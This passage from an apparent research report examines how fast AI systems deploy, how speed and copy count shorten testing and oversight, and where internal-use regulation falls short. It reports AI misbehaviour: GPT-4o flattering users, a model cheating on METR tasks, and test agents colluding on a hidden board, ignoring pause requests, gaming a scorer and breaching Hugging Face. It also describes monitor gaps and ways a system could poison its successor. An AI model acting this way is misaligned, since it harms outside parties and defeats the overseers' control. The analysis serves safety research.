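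*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Finding no bottleneck is weaker than finding evidence that acceleration will continue. A company whose rate of progress doubles once and then holds steady looks the same during the first year as a company at the start of an explosion. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of growth. A second doubling of the pace, without a matching increase in chips, would be much stronger evidence than the first.

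Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every AI safety discussion he comes across in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. Putting many untested copies to work could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion.

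## How quickly can a new system come into wide use?

A developer can run a new model on its own machines within minutes and switch millions of existing customers to it within days, but a hospital may take years to let the same model choose treatments. Whether developers put new systems to work "at once" therefore depends on who will use them.

### Inside the developer

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte. A 400-gigabit-per-second network link, common in AI data centres, can copy that to another machine in 20 seconds. The company's researchers already have the accounts and software to use the model, so nobody has to negotiate a contract or learn a new tool.

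Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model can move gradually from experimental use to work the company relies on, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

Handing work over to a model takes longer than loading the model. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude does with only high-level supervision took about five months to rise from 1% to 26%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, adds that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but does none of it entirely without people. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude itself judged how automated each kind of task was, so the figures aren't independent evidence of its contribution.

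Five months is much longer than 20 seconds, but very fast for an organisation to change how it works. Part of the delay was probably spent waiting for better models, so a system that was good enough from the start might take over the work sooner.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. People still choose the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

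### Behind a service people already use

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without its customers having to do anything. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that for nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. It also reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 came with a switcher that chose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, are the best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly.

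A company can also change how many actions its system takes without asking for permission. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported on 10 August that Anthropic would change the default setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, for all Pro, Max and Team subscribers on 14 August. The agent had asked for permission before every action, but under the new default an automatic classifier approves most actions instead. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the new setting applied to about half of a typical user's working week.

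Businesses that build their own products on a model can often choose which version they use, so they can wait to switch until they have tested the new one. A shortage of chips can also slow a replacement. If the new model needs four times as much computing per request, the same chips can handle only a quarter as many requests, and the company may have to ration access.

### New users and new firms

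Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal AI agent on 8 September. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Fewer people use Muse regularly than have set it up. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that about a quarter of them use it every day, which would be some 2.5 million people. Internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that, some weeks after the launch, slightly more than 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week.

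But those who do use it have quickly given it a lot of access. They connect it to their email and calendars, and let it buy things through a service linked to their bank accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand was so high that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

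Chips limit how widely a new system can be used. Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, about a hundred times as many as have accounts now. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient. If each person used it as much as today's users do, Meta would still need about ten times as much computing after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Adoption is also uneven. A 2025 report by Anthropic found that use of Claude, relative to what the size of the working-age population would predict, was 4.6 times the predicted level in Singapore and a fifth of the predicted level in Nigeria. Firms that adopt AI often hand over whole tasks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude involved automation rather than collaboration.

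### The case for slowness

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. The last stage is the least predictable because many people have to agree. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems with the delay are obvious.

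By this reasoning, we can learn very little from Muse's first six weeks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. The early figure includes curious people who will try anything new, and two months is too short for most of them to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", since diffusion depends on how many people use a system, for how long and for what.

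Delays are expected to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors can be sued for malpractice, and they answer to professional codes and medical device regulators.

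Radiology is a more ambiguous example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is good evidence that AI hasn't replaced radiologists, but weaker evidence of slow adoption, since 250 models in nine years is a lot for one hospital.

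Most of these figures also predate capable agents. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Programmers don't need a licence and can usually undo a mistake, so use can grow quickly in programming and still grow slowly in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would remove the delays, because most of them lie outside the AI system. Anthropic partly agrees. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the company's examples of things that no amount of intelligence can speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or waiting for the election date set by a constitution.

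They concede that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly, which they think has made adoption slightly faster overall, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption is less important to their case for safety than their belief that people can keep control of AI systems even without solving the problem of misalignment. They don't think keeping control looks particularly hard.

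### Does internal use escape the delays?

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed", but a company that uses AI to develop AI does both at once. It invents the method, builds the tool, trains its own staff to use it and reorganises their work, usually without waiting for a customer or a licensing board. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect delay in a hospital, but few of them apply to an AI laboratory.

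The harm a system could do if nobody outside the laboratory used it is less obvious. Kwon and Casper explain that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Companies sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems.

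With that access, a misaligned system could do damage far beyond the company. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" the development of its successor. If the tests missed the fault, the developer would then release the successor, and every existing customer would receive it with the next update. That would expose the chatbot's users, even if the hospital stayed safe for years.

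A system could also get out through the internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems from a test that was supposed to be isolated. An employee with the right permissions could instead use an unrestricted model to cause harm, and Chan and colleagues worry that people with secret access to leading systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

Small faults might also build up from one generation to the next. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that such faults could become more common and harder to understand, "until we lose control of them".

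Such a system would still have to share chips with paying customers and wait for experiments and training runs, which would slow it down. If it tampered with a successor, the change would have to survive further training and testing. Companies can also block individual actions. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitor that checks actions before they happen stopped more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. That count doesn't include any harmful actions the monitor missed.

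Many of these restraints are under the developer's control, unlike malpractice law or a constitution. A company that is falling behind its competitors can give its research agents more chips, shorten the tests or loosen the monitoring. Outsiders can prevent this only if they know about it and have the power to object.

### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper examined how American and European rules on leading AI systems treat internal use. Two state laws signed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address it directly. They require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter.

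State laws require the developers they cover to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report concerns. But the laws require a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others.

Both laws expect a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes its most capable models as in extensive internal use, so Anthropic could hardly argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. A competitor that used its models just as much could set a higher threshold for "extensive" use.

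Quarterly reports may also be too slow. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may have very different abilities, even if the company considered each change too small to report. Systems could change much more between reports during an intelligence explosion. Near the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, software could become nearly sixteen times better between one summary and the next. Regulators would not receive the underlying test data to check either summary.

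The European Union's AI Act is less explicit but may apply more broadly. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". An explanatory passage in the Act says that a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in regular internal use. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research, but they don't think this exemption covers work to speed up the development of commercial models, and nobody has yet tested these boundaries.

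Even when the Act covers a model, regulators may learn little about it. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. If courts decide that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, developers might have to provide the detailed report for these models too.

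The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would have to know which companies to ask. Its ban on deploying systems that break the rules would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

Chan and colleagues returned to the question in September 2026, citing Kwon and Casper's paper and a later study, Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. They concluded that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which figures companies must report. For now, the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

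## How do speed and numbers cut the time for testing and oversight?

A regulator who reads quarterly summaries would be among the last to learn of a fault. The company's own staff can watch the system directly, but large numbers of fast copies make their job harder too. The copies do more before anyone reacts, and a fault that is very rare in any one copy can occur daily across all of them. If the copies also speed up research, the next system may arrive before anyone understands the current one.

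### More happens before anyone reacts

A simple formula gives the number of things a system does before someone stops it:

acts before a stop = copies × acts per hour × (detection delay + time to stop)

The *detection delay* is the time between the first harmful act and someone noticing it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI, and each does something once a minute, such as editing a file or sending a message. If staff take seven hours to notice a problem and one more to shut the system down, the copies carry out 1,000 × 60 × 8 = 480,000 acts in those eight hours, compared with 480 for one employee working at the same rate.

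Extra speed raises the total just as extra copies do. If each copy finished its work 5.6 times faster, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the professional tasks that Cerebras timed, the total would rise to about 2.7 million. Speed also makes each copy harder to follow. At 750 tokens a second, a copy writes about 2 million words an hour, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute 140 hours to read.

The company could check a sample instead. The 1,000 copies carry out 1.44 million acts a day, so a 1% sample contains 14,400. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, checking a day's sample takes 1,200 hours, or an eight-hour day for 150 people. Real workloads are already much larger. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and checking 1% of them at the same rate would take about 5,200 full-time reviewers, around half the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

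A sample also takes time to reveal a problem. If one act in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% sample will include a harmful act about once every million acts. With 1,000 copies, a million acts take about 17 hours and include about 100 harmful ones. With 100,000 copies, they take only ten minutes, so reviewers could find the problem sooner, but the company would need 15,000 of them to check each sampled act as soon as it happened.

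Some companies already seem to be reviewing less. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 software developers, which show a 31.3% rise in code changes that went into use without review. In a separate survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, yet 78% reported more failures that they could trace to it. Neither source follows individual changes from review to failure, so they don't prove that the missing reviews caused the failures.

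### Rare faults become common

Testing before release is supposed to find faults while only a few copies are running. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore usually treat 3/n as the highest failure rate compatible with passing all n tests.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system handling 100 million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show this. Bringing the upper limit down to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests.

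Experiments confirm that small tests miss many harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When the researchers took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

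The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often false. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real customers, and the model identified conventional tests as tests almost 100% of the time. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model notices tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

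### Copies fail together

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. But copies of one model share their faults, so if one copy mishandles an invoice, the others will probably mishandle it too.

This can bunch failures together without changing their average number. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 could mean 30,000 failures every day, or none for 99 days and 3 million on the hundredth, when a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices. A company that had planned for the average would be unprepared for that day.

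Shared faults also make tests less informative. Suppose the company ran its 10,000 tests by trying 100 situations 100 times each. If failure depends entirely on the situation, the repeats add nothing, and the company has in effect run only 100 tests. The highest failure rate compatible with the results then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, or 3 million failures a day. Real systems fall in between, because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. But the situation still matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

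Using one copy to check another is less reliable when both tend to miss the same errors. If each misses one error in 100 and their mistakes are independent, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, one in 100 still gets through.

### Forecasting faults that nobody has seen

A company can't run 300 million tests by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare behaviour from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely each of many prompts was to produce a bad answer. A prompt that looks safe after one try may still produce a bad answer once in a million tries. They then studied how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

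They found that if p is the probability that the worst prompt produces the bad answer, −log p tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the bad answer once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method then predicts an exponent of about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or roughly once in 460 tries, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or roughly once in 60.

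Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but they tested this only with multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does in practice.

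The largest jump they tested was a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million daily tasks is a factor of 100,000. They also assumed that customers would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but customers often find new uses for a more capable system.

Later researchers have tried to measure very small probabilities directly, using *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that the bad behaviour becomes common, then correct for the change. If the altered model misbehaves once in ten tries, and each of those bad answers is 1,000 times as likely as in the original model, the original misbehaves about once in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this technique and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

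Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the experiments that were easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But their models had at most 2.6 billion weights, and with 128 samples each, their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

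Both techniques require access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only the models' answers for *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often each model would write extremely long replies. Because they generated the prompts mathematically, their figures are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often customers will get such replies.

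A company that wants to fix a rare fault also needs realistic examples of it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion answers from a very small model and compared many ways of producing such examples with less sampling. Simple methods, such as instructing the model to show the behaviour, gave unrepresentative examples. The methods that gave the most realistic examples still had to sample the model a very large number of times.

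The most practical method so far replays real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model write another. OpenAI used this method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour before it released GPT-5.4, and also tested it on earlier releases. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. GPT-5.2 was no more likely to classify replayed conversations as tests than real ones.

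OpenAI has also replayed 120,000 sessions in which its employees used coding agents, to see how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, and OpenAI knew this before deployment.

The method can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. If each task is a single message, a fault slightly rarer than that would still cause nearly 500 failures a day in a system that handles 100 million tasks a day.

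### The next system arrives too soon

Suppose it takes six weeks to test a new system properly. If a company releases one every six months, the testers finish with about 20 weeks to spare, and the developers can apply the results to the next system. If it releases one every five weeks, the next system comes out a week before testing on the previous one ends.

A single team that tests the systems one after another falls a week further behind with each system. It starts testing the tenth system nine weeks late and finishes 15 weeks after that system's release, when its third successor comes out. The company can clear this backlog by hiring a second team, but that doesn't shorten any one test, so every result still arrives a week after the next system is released.

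At the end of the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, a year of today's progress would also take five weeks. A company that then released a system every five weeks would make twice as much progress between releases as a company that releases one every six months today. To keep the jumps the same size, it would have to release a system every two and a half weeks. Ord warns that larger jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of the systems in between.

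People may also get worse at testing. Chan and colleagues expect that as staff do less of the research themselves, they will lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A test that takes six weeks now might then take longer, while the time between releases shrinks.

This argument is weaker if frequent releases are small. A minor update probably keeps most of the previous version's strengths and faults, so testers can concentrate on what has changed.

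### How long testers get now

Companies rarely publish how long their own tests take, but they often say how long outside testers had access. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 to help, and spot-checked them.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
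| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | about three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
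| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median is eight days. The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks (about 20 working days) before its release but spent only three of those weeks on the evaluation. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

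The table understates the total amount of testing because the companies also run their own tests, and an outside group that has tested earlier models already has most of its tools ready. The table also leaves out models with no published duration.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI has shortened its testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for newer models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies one of the newer models as o3. METR had about three weeks with o3, so not every tester was limited to days. According to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*, a brief summary of the same report, some of GPT-4's dangers took two months of testing to find. Hardly any tester in the table had enough time to find such dangers.

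Releases also come more often than every six months. According to miclchen's dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that. A six-week test would take up more than half of either gap.

Extra weeks of testing don't always help. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

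METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported much of the bad behaviour. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't determine whether it has with a traditional test before release, however long, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Governments can lengthen or shorten the time for testing and oversight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a US executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and focuses on computer security. teiss reports that OpenAI postponed the public release of GPT-5.6 while it worked with the administration. The White House completed its testing framework in August,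 but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

In the same month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) cited reports that the institute would get no early access to the two companies' new models. The US administration had asked developers not to share them. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

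All these tests come before public release, but that may still be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that companies should look for dangers throughout development, because internal use can cause harm. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that by July 2026 Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months, and argues that such a delay doesn't help unless the company also delays development and internal use. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since committed to wait 14 days before using a new leading model for its own AI research.

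### What copies can share out

Copying makes some tests much faster. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day takes 300 million clean tests. A company whose chips can handle 100 million tasks a day could run them in three days if it delayed its customers' tasks. Copies can split up question sets, simulated tasks and replayed conversations because no test depends on the result of another.

Judging the results is harder. At one minute each, a person would need 2,500 years of full-time work to judge 300 million answers. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but it can't easily check whether advice was honest. The company would have to use other AI systems to judge that, and it would first need to know how reliable those systems are.

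Other tests need to run for a long time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists problems that are hard to bring out in a short test: those that appear only when many agents interact, when a task is very long, or when a system builds up memories. If a fault appears only after an agent has kept notes for a month, a thousand agents that have each run for an hour won't show it. A faster model can produce a month's worth of notes sooner, unless the notes are about its dealings with people, because a month's worth of emails from people still takes a month to arrive.

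Investigation also has to proceed in order. A tester notices something odd, guesses the cause, runs an experiment to check the guess, and uses the result to choose the next question. If each round takes three days, ten rounds take a month, however many copies of the AI the company runs. Experiments with human volunteers, such as tests of whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, can't go faster than the volunteers can work.

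Amdahl's law also applies to testing. Suppose a six-week test has 30 days of work that can be divided among copies and 12 days that can't. With ten times as many copies, the test takes 15 days, and with unlimited copies it still takes 12. Either would be short enough for a release every five weeks, but not for one every ten days. If 30 of the days were instead spent waiting for real time to pass, the test would take at least a month with any number of copies.

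### When 480,000 acts do little harm

The first formula gives the total number of acts, most of which are harmless. If one in 10,000 does damage, 480,000 acts include 48 harmful ones, although a fault shared by the agents could make the number far higher. The important number is how many of those harmful acts someone can undo. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, even after a thousand agents have edited it, as long as the agents can't alter the backups. But once an agent has sent out private medical records, nobody can take them back.

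Automatic stops can make the total much smaller. Slack, a workplace messaging company, found that customers treated an interruption of less than about ten minutes as a "blip". sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025) gives the targets it then set for faulty updates to its own software: automatic detection and repair within 10 minutes, repair by hand within 20, and detection before an update reaches 10% of its machines. If a company met those targets with 1,000 agents, the result would be very different:

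| Response | Copies running | Acts before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and stop within 8 hours | 1,000 | 480,000 |
| Repair by hand within 20 minutes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Automatic repair within 10 minutes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Automatic repair, with 10% of copies running | 100 | 1,000 |

These targets are for faults that are easy to see, such as a broken messaging service, which produces error reports and customer complaints. An agent that quietly copies confidential files may cause no errors. A switch that can stop every copy in one second would save only one of the eight hours in the original example, because staff spend the other seven unaware that anything is wrong.

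Releasing a system to a few customers first also helps with rare faults. Google's guide *Canarying Releases* explains that some defects appear only when real customers use a service, so a company should try a new version on a small part of its traffic. If 1% of the 100 million daily tasks went to the new system, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would cause 300 failures on the first day instead of 30,000. Someone would still notice 300 failures if they were visible. But a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks would take ten days to appear on average, so the company would have to wait before expanding the release. And if one failure could be catastrophic, even a small trial is dangerous.

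Narrow permissions work even when nobody notices the fault. Suppose one act in 100 is hard to reverse, such as a payment or a message to a customer, and the company requires a person to approve each of these. The 1,000 copies would produce 600 requests an hour. If each request took five minutes to review, 50 people would have to be on duty at all times. This is expensive, but the other 99% of acts can run at full speed with much less risk.

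Permissions are hardest to narrow in AI research, where an agent needs to edit training code and start experiments to be useful. Each edit is easy to reverse on the day it is made, but if a harmful one goes unnoticed until the company has trained and released a new model, undoing it means repeating a training run that may have taken three months.

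## What have incidents with fast or numerous agents shown?

Several companies have lost control of fast or numerous automated systems for minutes, days or weeks. One of the best-documented cases involved no AI, so it shows what speed can do without misalignment.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new trading software, but an employee had failed to install it on one of the company's eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that this server ran an old, unused function, which kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes the server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and agreed to a merger before the end of the year.

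Staff saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Losses were running at $10 million a minute, so stopping all trading first and investigating afterwards would have been much cheaper.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company hadn't designed these emails as alarms and nobody acted on them.

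### An update that reached everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Users posted conversations in which it praised bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded from users' complaints and its own monitoring that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, so it could reverse the update almost as quickly as it had released it.

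OpenAI's tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users quickly noticed the flattery because it was visible in ordinary conversations.

Nobody knows how much harm the update did. If one in 100,000 weekly users had acted on bad advice, that would have been 5,000 people, and restoring the old model couldn't have undone what they did.

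### How 1,200 isolated agents became a group

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board that one agent had started, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

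Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead, and broke into Hugging Face partly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

In this case, even copies that aimed only to have their own task marked as a success had a reason to help one another, because a general method of fooling the scorer would help them all. Some agents went further and ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information.

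Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. The agents also interfered with one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause, but Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

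The attack began in earnest on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents went from controlling one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents gained nothing, because the real scorer didn't make the check they were trying to fool.

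The 700 agents took relatively few actions in total. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is fewer than three a minute, or about 25 per agent. A large team of human hackers could have carried out that many, although it might have needed longer to plan them.

### Seven weeks of warnings

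Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them before they had used up their task budgets. Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that they reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

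OpenAI took longer to notice. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in its own systems, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. It stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but six days later it found another version still running.

OpenAI had received much earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to agents misusing an internal software service, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

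By the next day the agents had built a new board. OpenAI had trained the research model while the original board existed, and erasing the messages didn't change the model's weights. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model also found some material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the same service.

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company calculates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff also had weeks to act on earlier signs, so speed doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack.

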